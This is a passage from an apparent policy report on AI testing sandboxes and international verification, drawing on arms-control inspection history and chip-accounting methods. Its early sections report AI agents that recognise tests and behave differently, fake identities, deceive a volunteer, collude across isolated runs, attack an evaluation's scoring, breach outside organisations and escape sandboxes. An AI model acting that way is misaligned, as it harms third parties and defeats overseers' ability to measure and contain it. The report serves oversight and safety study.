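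A regulator would have judged Astra the safer model from OpenAI's figures alone and the less safe one from the British figures alone. This is a good reason for a sandbox plan to include the situations in which a control is most likely to matter, even if they are rare in ordinary use. But the British figure was measured with the classifiers off, so it shows the danger the classifiers have to contain, not how often a member of the public could get Astra to do the same.

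### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine all of these results. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found signs of it in at least two of the 156 English tasks (1.3%) for one model and at least five (3.2%) for the other. One agent created a fake identity and used it in an official application, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

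These rates are minimums because the graders could notice awareness only when the agent wrote something that revealed it, and they did not count cases in other languages. The agents sometimes got a clue from the test itself, such as a simulated website that rejected commands the real one accepts. Seah and colleagues recommend making the tools more realistic, which should reduce awareness but takes more work.

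A model's belief that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects to be judged, which makes it look safer than it is. The agent with the fake identity apparently completed a harmful task because it thought the task was an exercise. The British runs of July 2026 are open to the same doubt. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent thought the volunteer was fictional, it might have behaved better had it known he was real. The incident is more alarming if it did know.

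More runs do not cure the problem. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves safely when it does. When it believes it is in real use, it fails with probability *q*. The testers will then observe a failure rate of

(1 − *a*) × *q*

If *q* is 5% and the model recognises 90% of tests, the observed rate will be about 0.5%. In 3,000 runs the testers should see about 15 failures and would calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.8%, far below the true rate of 5%. With 30,000 runs the interval would be narrower and would still exclude the true rate. If the model recognised every test, it would never fail one, however many the testers ran.

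Testers could correct for this by dividing the observed rate by 1 − *a*, but only if they knew *a*. Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates *a*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The correction also assumes that the tests a model recognises are otherwise like the ones it doesn't, but the most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise.

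Developers have begun to acknowledge the limits of what they can learn from reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI listed evaluation awareness among the limitations of its results on Astra, and wrote in a separate safety overview that auditors need techniques beyond examining a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One alternative is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, where a monitor can check it and the model has no particular reason to suspect a test. At the hospital, the testers could copy the layout and typing errors of real records into the dummy ones, then check whether the agent makes about as many mistakes on both.

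Regulators will find it easier to trust test results for a simple dose monitor, which can't detect that it is being tested, than for a control that is itself a frontier model.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

In the British test, the institute itself had opened the internet connection, and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. The agents did not break out of the software sandbox separating them from the institute's other systems. In two other cases that summer, the tests failed to keep agents within the limits their developers had intended.

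During a cyber evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main purpose was to find out how the evaluation scored its results. Because they were attacking the measurement itself, their scores would have been worthless even if Hugging Face had not been harmed. The agents also could not be treated as 1,200 independent runs, because they had communicated with each other.

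Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach dated from April, and malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A few days later, the UK institute disclosed its own incident and a second testing organisation reported more cases. Some of the attempts compromised outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

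These organisations are among the world's most experienced testers of AI agents. A national regulator opening its first sandbox for agents will probably have fewer specialists and less practice, so it should test the containment before it tests the control. At the hospital, engineers would have to show that the agent in the dummy ward cannot reach the live ordering system or the internet, and that someone would notice within minutes if it did.

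The UK institute has drawn similar lessons and will require its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It also advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit the possible damage in advance. A regulator could write each of these measures into a sandbox plan, along with a duty to warn outsiders affected by a test.

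The people at risk had not agreed to take part. In a joint sandbox, someone like the volunteer whom the British agent tried to deceive might live in a third country that had no say in the sandbox plan. States would need to agree beforehand who must notify him and who must compensate him for any loss.

A test environment that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a web browser's software sandbox and, on a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that a model with such abilities needs safeguards against both misuse and its own unauthorised actions, including during development. Testers therefore have to check the environment again before each new model enters. They should do so with simulated targets and no outside connection, because a first test on the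 open internet could repeat the accidents of 2026.

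## Trials that came before arms control inspectorates

Governments tested ways to check on one another decades before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Before several arms control agreements, scientists and officials rehearsed how to detect a nuclear explosion from abroad, search a chemical plant, or confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. These trials resembled joint sandboxes because the participants agreed on the scope beforehand and tested a method under controlled conditions. They offer some evidence on step 5 of the path to an AI agency, in which states give an international body the authority to check who complies.

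### Seismic tests before the test-ban treaty

Many governments had wanted to ban all nuclear tests since the mid-1950s, but they disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so monitors have to detect and locate each event, then work out which of the two it was. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, to design a worldwide monitoring system. Such groups have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing from VERTIC, a London verification non-profit. The group met until 1996 and organised three large monitoring tests.

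| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| International data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Length | Two months | 42 days | Five years |

In the first test, seismic stations sent in only measurements taken from their recordings, using the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm combined the measurements, calculated where each event had happened, and sent lists back to all participants. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) describes a system in which each country would then judge for itself whether a nuclear test had taken place. Both superpowers took part, although the list of stations includes only one in the Soviet Union.

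In a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the group called the test very successful but said some areas needed more work. Its members disagreed about the purpose of the work. Some delegations considered it "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others thought the needs of a treaty lay outside the group's technical task. The group still continued, perhaps because the equipment had to work under either view.

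For the 1991 test, most stations also sent the recordings themselves, and a fourth centre, in Canberra, joined the other three. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) received the preliminary results two months later. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres, and about 60% by at least three. The group had not yet explained why the results differed so much. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes also got unexpectedly different scores when they ran the same maths test on the same model.

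About a fifth of the 65,000 wave readings also arrived after the deadline, and the centres left more than half of all readings unmatched to any event. Around half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the system picked up many small quarry blasts there and covered Africa and South America thinly. Fifteen years after its founding, the group still had not begun to study how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, a task it called crucial for states monitoring a test ban. For the next test, the group replaced the separate centres with a single one.

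The group decided on this third test in 1993 (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, *Norway's NDC*, 1996). One of its main aims was to supply technical information to the negotiators of a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, who began talks in Geneva in January 1994. Their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament think tank, required them to take the group's work into account.

By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations planned for the treaty were already taking part in the trial, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). Only 38 of the 120 planned auxiliary stations were. The trial had used too many auxiliary stations in North America, Europe and Australia because they were available, so the treaty's experts cut the number there and looked for sites in regions where few countries had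 been able to take part. A sandbox regulator whose volunteers all come from well-run hospitals would need to make a similar correction.

In *Monitoring a CTBT*, the seismologist Frode Ringdal (1996) reports that during the first year, getting countries to join was harder and slower than expected, and new participants often needed money or technical help from another government. In regions with good coverage, the network detected events about as well as theory predicted. This gave him confidence that it would do so elsewhere once the missing stations were in place. He also found it useful to have experts evaluate the system who understood it well but did not run it.

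Ringdal thought the procedures for authenticating data needed more work. Authentication matters because the state hosting a monitoring station might want to falsify the readings. The network also needed calibration before it could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area inspectors may search under the treaty.

Better seismology could not determine which demands governments would give up. In 1995 the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the treaty after ten years, and Britain and France gave up an exception for safety tests, according to the Acronym Institute. All three also abandoned the idea of permitting explosions below a certain size. That year negotiators also largely agreed on the monitoring system, including where the stations would go, and for this they could draw directly on the trial.

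VERTIC credits the seismologists with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. Ola Dahlman, who chaired the group for many years, concluded that technical work can begin before negotiations, or even without a commitment to negotiate. He also thought the group's formal link to the conference made it easier for states to pay for stations and tests. Both accounts come from interested parties, since Dahlman was judging his own group and VERTIC was exploring a similar one for nuclear disarmament. VERTIC's claim that the group was the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War is too strong, because the same conference also discussed chemical weapons.

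States began signing the treaty in September 1996, but it has never entered into force because not all of the 44 states that must ratify it have done so. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring system operates anyway. According to North and Stead, the trial ended in February 2000, when the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over from the experimental one. The network has since detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But a state can demand an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force, so the organisation can supply data on a suspicious event but cannot send inspectors.

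### Practice inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention

A ban on chemical weapons is hard to verify because ordinary factories use some of the same ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. During the 1980s, negotiators in Geneva planned routine inspections of declared plants and "challenge inspections", in which one state could ask inspectors to search a suspicious site in another at short notice. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, recalls in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that negotiators originally saw challenge inspections as rather dramatic measures of last resort. Governments worried that foreign inspectors would see military and commercial secrets.

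Many states therefore held practice inspections at their own facilities. In February 1989 West German officials inspected a plant that made a chemical on one of the draft convention's control lists, to see whether inspectors could confirm that it was not producing weapons. They followed a working paper from the previous September, according to their report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). In June the chairman of the talks on these exercises submitted a final report, the Conference on Disarmament's *National trial inspections* (1989), but the exercises continued. Yugoslavia, Canada and Iran submitted papers on theirs to the Conference in 1990.

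East Germany and Czechoslovakia later held trial challenge inspections at chemical plants, described in the German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) and the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a chemical facility* (1990). Countries from both sides of the old East–West divide thus took part, although each ran its trials mostly at home.

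In August 1989, West Germany practised a challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes how experts combined indirect signs with random on-site checks. It concludes that inspectors could dispel a suspicion of chemical weapons "with a fairly high degree of certainty" without requiring the host to disclose sensitive information.

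This result concerns an innocent host showing that it had complied. To learn how often inspectors would catch a guilty host, the organisers would have had to hide dummy chemical shells among the ordinary ammunition and count how many the inspectors found, much as the testers at the invented hospital planted faulty orders. The officials wanted to know how much effort it takes to reveal a violation, but they could not get a detection rate from a trial at a single depot.

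Britain ran a two-year programme of six practice challenge inspections at government sites, and two ministers gave Parliament slightly different accounts of its purpose. William Waldegrave said the trials would test the concept so that negotiators could draft effective provisions (Hansard, 1989). Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, described them as a test of whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, especially at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). A host who takes part mainly to learn how to protect secrets may be less interested in learning how to find hidden weapons.

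British and German officials later carried out two practice inspections together, and Britain also tried the method at civil chemical plants. Both sets of trials appear in CBW Events' document list, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. The joint inspections were probably the more demanding test, even though the two countries were allies, because an inspector from another government has less reason to be lenient with the host.

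Britain gave the conference its analysis of the six inspections in July 1990. A Guardian article the following January had the headline "CW talks likely to stay deadlocked", so the exercises had not been enough to produce an agreement. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand that the United States keep a small share of its chemical weapons until all states capable of making them had joined the treaty. Negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. It entered into force in 1997 and created a permanent inspectorate in The Hague.

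The final text kept challenge inspections but set generous time limits. According to Hansard's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that a state must give inspectors access to an undeclared site within 120 hours of receiving notice and to a declared one within 100. A host can use those days to cover secret equipment, but a dishonest host can also use them to remove evidence. By the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022, no state had requested such an inspection. Governments had rehearsed the procedure and the treaty authorised it, but using it would have meant openly accusing another state of cheating.

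### The IAEA before and after Iraq

The IAEA received its basic authority before it had much of a method. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency at the UN in December 1953. Under the bargain that followed, states would get help with nuclear technology in return for promising not to use that help for weapons. The agency's Statute entered into force in 1957, but its Board did not adopt its first safeguards rules until 1961. Those rules covered reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, which were mostly used for research.

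The agency then learned largely by inspecting. In 1962 the United States put four of its own reactors under agency safeguards, which gave the inspectors somewhere to practise. The Board extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964 and to plants that process nuclear fuel later in the decade. These rules covered particular facilities or materials, so a state could have other facilities that nobody inspected. The widest expansion of inspections followed a political decision in 1968, when governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty closed the gap on paper with a duty to accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, and the agency then worked out a model agreement to put the duty into practice.

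Under the new agreements, routine inspections were mainly limited to fixed points at declared facilities. Iraq showed the weakness of this arrangement. It had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up all material usable in nuclear weapons and to let IAEA inspectors search far more widely than before. The inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, much of it using electromagnets to separate the isotopes. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of the equipment. Part of the programme had been at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors already visited, in buildings that were not on their normal route.

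The earlier inspections had checked only whether Iraq had diverted declared material, so they could not have revealed a separate programme. The inspectors' stronger powers in 1991 came from a war and a Security Council resolution, and applied only to Iraq. The agency still needed a way to look for undeclared activity in other countries.

### Field trials in Programme 93+2

Events in South Africa and North Korea also added to the pressure for reform. South Africa gave up a secret nuclear arsenal, and the agency had to check that the country had accounted for all the material. In North Korea, samples suggested that the state had separated plutonium on occasions it had not declared. Participants in dialogues recorded by PNNL, a US government laboratory, trace the later reforms to these two cases and Iraq. An advisory group recommended that states be more transparent, but left others to decide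 what information this would require.

At the end of 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, which it planned to finish in two years. One of its main ideas was environmental sampling. A plant that enriches uranium releases microscopic particles, which settle on walls, equipment and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the proportions of different uranium isotopes in single particles. If a plant has declared uranium enriched to 5% and the cloth carries particles enriched to 90%, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

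Between September 1993 and March 1995, the agency ran field trials of sampling in 11 countries, mostly near nuclear facilities. Staff collected water, sediment, soil, plants and surface wipes. They worked with the member states to write procedures for handling samples, and laboratories showed that they could measure extremely small traces. Because the states had volunteered and the sites were known, the trials could show that sampling detects nuclear work nearby, but not how well it would find a plant at an unknown location that a state was trying to hide.

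The IAEA divided the resulting measures into two groups, according to whether it already had the legal authority to use them.

| | Part 1 measures | Part 2 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Environmental sampling where inspectors already had access, satellite images, earlier information on the design of facilities | Information about and access to every part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste |
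| Authority | Existing safeguards agreements | A new agreement with each state |
| Next step | The Board approved sampling from 1996 | States negotiated a model text in 1996–1997 |

Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue report in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* that the agency's Board of Governors approved sampling on the basis of the successful field trials. Inspectors began with enrichment plants and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). This is the clearest of the four cases in which a trial led directly to a decision.

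For the Part 2 measures, a committee of states had to negotiate a new legal text. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) fills three volumes because the talks produced so many records. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. It lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples at other locations. But each state decides whether to accept it, and by the end of March 2023, almost 26 years after the Board's approval, 141 had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

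The two groups are useful to compare because the same agency developed both at the same time, after the same scandal. A successful trial was enough for the agency to start using methods it already had authority for within about a year, but it had to persuade governments one by one to accept the others. The comparison is imperfect because the Part 2 measures were also more intrusive, and states might have resisted them for that reason under any legal arrangement.

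### The warhead exercises by Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway studied how foreign inspectors could watch a state dismantle its nuclear warheads without learning how the warheads work. No treaty required such inspections, but a future disarmament agreement might. The inspectors' knowledge would have to be limited because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. According to a presentation by the UK-Norway Initiative (2012), Britain offered in 2005 to cooperate with other countries on verification, contacted Norway in 2006, and began joint research the next year.

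The researchers worked on two tools. The first, managed access, is a set of procedures for letting inspectors into a sensitive building while hiding some things from them. The second, an information barrier, is a device that measures a property of a closed container, such as its radiation, and shows the inspectors only whether the result matches what they expect. Hoibraten (2011) calls the project the first of its kind between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. The partners chose to start with a single warhead, which they considered the "easiest" task.

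The UK and Norway based their exercises on a story about two invented countries, one of which had promised to dismantle a class of warheads and invited the other to watch, according to the UK government. To reduce the risk of leaks, the partners swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and hosted British inspectors in a mock dismantlement facility. In June 2009 the inspectors carried out the first field test of two prototype information barriers there, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010).

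An inspector can rely on an information barrier only if she believes the host has not rigged it, and the host must believe the inspector has not altered it to extract secrets. Both sides can examine the design together, as Britain and Norway did when they jointly built the prototypes, but some trust is still needed, and it is fragile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that in a separate exercise in 2010 and 2011, American and British participants found that events could easily disrupt their confidence in the process, even though they were close allies following a script and neither had a real reason to cheat. By 2015, when the UK-Norway Initiative published *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, "confidence in verification processes" had become a research area of its own.

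The exercises led to a larger one, which Britain and Norway held with Sweden and the United States at a British air base in 2017, and experts from many countries have since visited the site, as participants recall on the website of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. A UN expert group discussed setting up a body of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification, according to its *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). No treaty yet obliges a nuclear power to let foreign inspectors watch it dismantle a warhead.

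Disarmament verification is nonetheless popular with governments. In December 2016, 175 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on it, and none voted against. Participants at two workshops that VERTIC held in 2017 agreed that all states could probably support verification, although states might disagree on exactly what it meant. Governments can give this kind of support easily, because backing research into inspections doesn't commit them to disarm or to admit an inspector.

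### What trials contributed and what governments had to decide

The four programmes took place under different political conditions.

| Trials | Political basis when they began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic tests | No multilateral negotiations for the first decade | A working network, but the treaty is not in force |
| Chemical trial inspections | Negotiations already under way | A treaty in force, with an inspectorate |
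| Programme 93+2 | An existing agency with partial authority | New methods at once, and wider powers where states accepted them |
| UK-Norway exercises | No negotiations | Further exercises, no treaty |

Participants in all four programmes found out whether a method could work and how much access it needed. The seismologists discovered that four centres could disagree about the same earthquakes, and the nuclear inspectors learned how to collect traces without contaminating them. The chemical and warhead exercises mostly tested how little a host could show and still convince a visitor. Governments can negotiate more easily over a specific request, such as access to one building within 24 hours, than over inspection in general.

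The trials also trained people. Many of the seismologists later helped build the test-ban treaty's verification system, according to VERTIC, and Ringdal found that the third test had improved skills at national data centres. An AI agency would need experienced testers from many countries, and joint sandboxes could train some of them even if no government accepted another country's test results.

None of the programmes gave an inspector the right to enter a building against a state's wishes. That right came from a treaty, an agreement made under a treaty or, in Iraq, the Security Council after a war. The order of events also varied more than the five-step path suggests. The seismologists began almost two decades before multilateral negotiations, the chemical trials took place during negotiations, and the IAEA was more than 35 years old when it tested environmental sampling.

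This supports a weaker version of step 5. Trials can prepare a method before governments want it, so that negotiators can later adopt it faster than if they had to invent it. These cases give little support to the stronger version, that successful trials lead states to grant authority. By 2026 the seismic network had been operating for more than 25 years, but the treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force.

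### How far four cases can be trusted

These cases are not a random sample. Each is well known partly because it produced something worth recording, and three of the four programmes ended with an agreed international text. Trials that officials abandoned would have left fewer documents. Anyone who counted only the trials that preceded treaties would overestimate their effect, just as someone who read only the successful exit reports would overestimate how well the hospital's monitor works.

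Trials seem to be neither necessary for an inspectorate nor sufficient to create one. The IAEA was founded without long trials. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the first disarmament agreement with routine on-site inspections, also began without them. American and Soviet inspectors started visiting each other's missile sites in mid-1988, although their governments had never before conducted such inspections on each other. In the 1990s, several states tried out visits to biological facilities for a planned protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

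Trials might make a treaty more likely, but that is hard to show. Governments are more willing to pay for expensive trials when they already expect an agreement, so the same political will may produce both the trial and the treaty. Britain and West Germany ran their chemical inspections when a draft convention already existed, and the seismologists planned their largest test just before negotiations began. The studies of financial sandboxes had a similar problem with start-ups that applied just as they were ready to raise money.

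Participants' accounts also tend to credit the trials, since organisers rarely say their own work had no effect. Historians could test these accounts by searching negotiating records for delegations that changed position after a trial. There is good evidence that trials influenced technical choices, such as the Board's approval of sampling and the treaty's inclusion of seismic stations from the experiment. It is much harder to find a government that agreed to be inspected because a trial had gone well.

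## What an international AI body would need to know

The kind of international body that governments want determines which methods are worth rehearsing. An inspectorate would check companies and states itself. A certifier would judge how well each state regulates its own companies. Members of a network would only help one another test AI systems. Sandboxes could supply much more of the necessary knowledge for a network than for an inspectorate.

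| Design | What it would have to find out | What sandboxes could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Whether declarations are true, and whether anyone is doing undeclared work | Practice at checking declarations, and some practice at searching |
| Certifier, like the International Civil Aviation Organization | Whether national regulators enforce adequate rules | Records of how regulators test and what they do after a failure |
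| Network for joint testing | Whether different testers get the same result, and if not, why | Test cases, logs, methods and trained staff |

### An inspectorate on the IAEA model

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking an AI agreement into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, which means checking that a model was produced as its developer claims and that its test results are genuine. They must also confirm that nobody is using chips in undeclared ways, in known data centres or at hidden sites. This working paper, by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so inspectors would need other methods for anything smaller.

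#### IAEA tools and their AI equivalents

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, and discussed three of the tools in detail. She judged how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether one country could set it up alone, who would want it, and whether it would take a year or decades.

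| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information on nuclear activity | Public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and incidents | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by states, beyond their legal duties | Extra reports by developers on computing use, attacks by testers and outside audits | Medium | Companies have to be willing |
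| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | Someone must have the power to demand it |

The IAEA's database is quite simple. Software searches the web for chosen keywords twice a day and tags the results by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard each item. A similar database for AI would miss a lot, as Krawec admits, but it could help inspectors notice when a company's declaration conflicts with its job advertisements or chip orders. The IAEA relies on comparing what a state reports with what inspectors collect and what other sources reveal, so a false declaration has to be consistent with all of this evidence to go undetected.

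Of the three tools, the two that supplement the IAEA's main work carry over to AI most easily. The itemised list, where nuclear accounting begins, is the least feasible because no international AI body exists to demand it. Many of the agency's other tools measure nuclear material, which has no direct counterpart in AI. All the ratings are Krawec's own judgement, and a trial could show that some are wrong.

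Inspectors also learn less from a list of chips than from a list of plutonium. A state has to take plutonium out of the declared stock to put it in a bomb, so missing material is a warning sign. But a chip can be used to break the rules without leaving its rack, so inspectors need to know what it has been used for as well as where it is.

#### Checking chips and models

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries such as the United States and China could check on each other. In their simplest method, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. These inspections could start at once if states let the inspectors in.

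Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip must be near the server. But a cheat who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

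To show that a data centre has not carried out a forbidden training run, its operators could account for how they used their chips. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A forbidden run would then take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run would use about 8% of them. If inspectors can confirm how more than 92% of those chip-hours were used, too few remain for a forbidden run. If they can confirm only 80%, enough remain for two. If a better algorithm made an equally dangerous model possible with a tenth of the computing, the operators would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours.

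Splitting the work between sites makes this harder. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could together complete the run in about 29 days, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small sites too. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users, but not the constant exchange of data that training across many groups requires.

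Inspectors could check an operator's log by rerunning part of the declared work. They would need a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and Scher and Thiergart concede that this would be hard to achieve.

Testing a rival's model raises a different problem, because the rival might submit a safer model than the one it uses. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. A model could be tested there, and inspectors could confirm that it was identical to the one in use. But current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Even a genuine result would be useful only if the test was good, and sandbox trials could help by showing which tests find real flaws.

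Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each meant to give largely independent evidence of compliance.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they have run | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs more research |
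| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up | Could fit existing chips, but needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and intercepted messages | Already in use elsewhere, but hard for others to check |

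The first three could probably be cheated until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also thought most of their methods needed years of research. They expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues think this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The number of working layers greatly affects the chance of detection. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would all miss it about once in 64 cases. With only the three that rely on people, that would rise to once in eight, if they failed independently. But these three could easily fail together, because a secret project with a small, loyal staff is hard for any of them to uncover. In the worst case, they would do no better than a single layer and miss half of all violations.

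#### What states could rehearse

Three parts of this work would suit a joint sandbox, as long as the organisers plant violations for the inspectors to find:

- **Data centre visits.** The host removes some chips or lists some that don't exist, and the organisers count how many of the discrepancies the visitors notice. Belfield's plan ends with trial audits of large data centres, and planted discrepancies would show how well the audits worked.
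- **Protected access to models.** The host sometimes substitutes a weaker model for the one it declared. The hospital could play the same trick by submitting one version of its monitor for testing and installing another on the ward.
- **Chip accounting.** The host hides a small training run among thousands of ordinary jobs, and the inspectors try to find it from the logs and power readings.

The host's regulator would have to promise not to penalise the host for planted violations, which would be a form of regulatory relief. The first exercise could use a published model, as the AI security institutes did in their joint tests. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes, perhaps run with AI security institutes, and want companies or intelligence agencies to test the equipment by attacking it. A successful trial on 1,000 chips would not establish whether the method works on 100,000.

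The search for hidden work is harder to rehearse because the organisers have to do the hiding. They could put 5,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse and give inspectors a month to find it using electricity records, shipping data and satellite images. This would show how often inspectors find a site hidden in that way, but a government determined to cheat could prepare for years and avoid every method the exercise had tested.

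Suppose inspectors find the warehouse in 80% of exercises and, before a real search, think there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden site. If the 80% rate holds in real searches and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if they would find only 20% of sites hidden by a determined government, it falls to about 8%. The exercises can't establish which detection rate applies to a real search.

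People also behave differently in an exercise. An engineer who reports a pretend violation doesn't risk prison, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to reveal their best sources to practise with a rival. Yet such sources may be what exposes a real programme. Iraq hid a large nuclear programme while IAEA inspectors were correctly counting its declared material, and more practice at counting would not have helped them find it.

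*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" as one of the difficulties. Finding one hidden data centre proves a violation, but no number of visits to declared data centres can rule one out.

### A certifier of jurisdictions

An international body that certified states would leave most inspection to them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify the states that adopt and enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. To qualify, a state might have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The scheme would not cover military AI.

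Trager and colleagues take the idea largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. The US aviation regulator, however, can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to large markets therefore has a strong reason to meet the standards.

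The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does something similar for rules against money laundering. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations, and assessors from other countries check how well they comply, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud*. The FATF may put countries that do badly on its "grey list", which can deter investors and make banking more expensive.

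Trager (2026) made the case again in Foreign Affairs in December, this time arguing that governments could act quickly. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China, but argues that a summit declaration would be enough to create a standards body, because the FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 communiqué. The FATF has since grown from 16 members to 40. It also adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, so such a body can react quickly to an incident.

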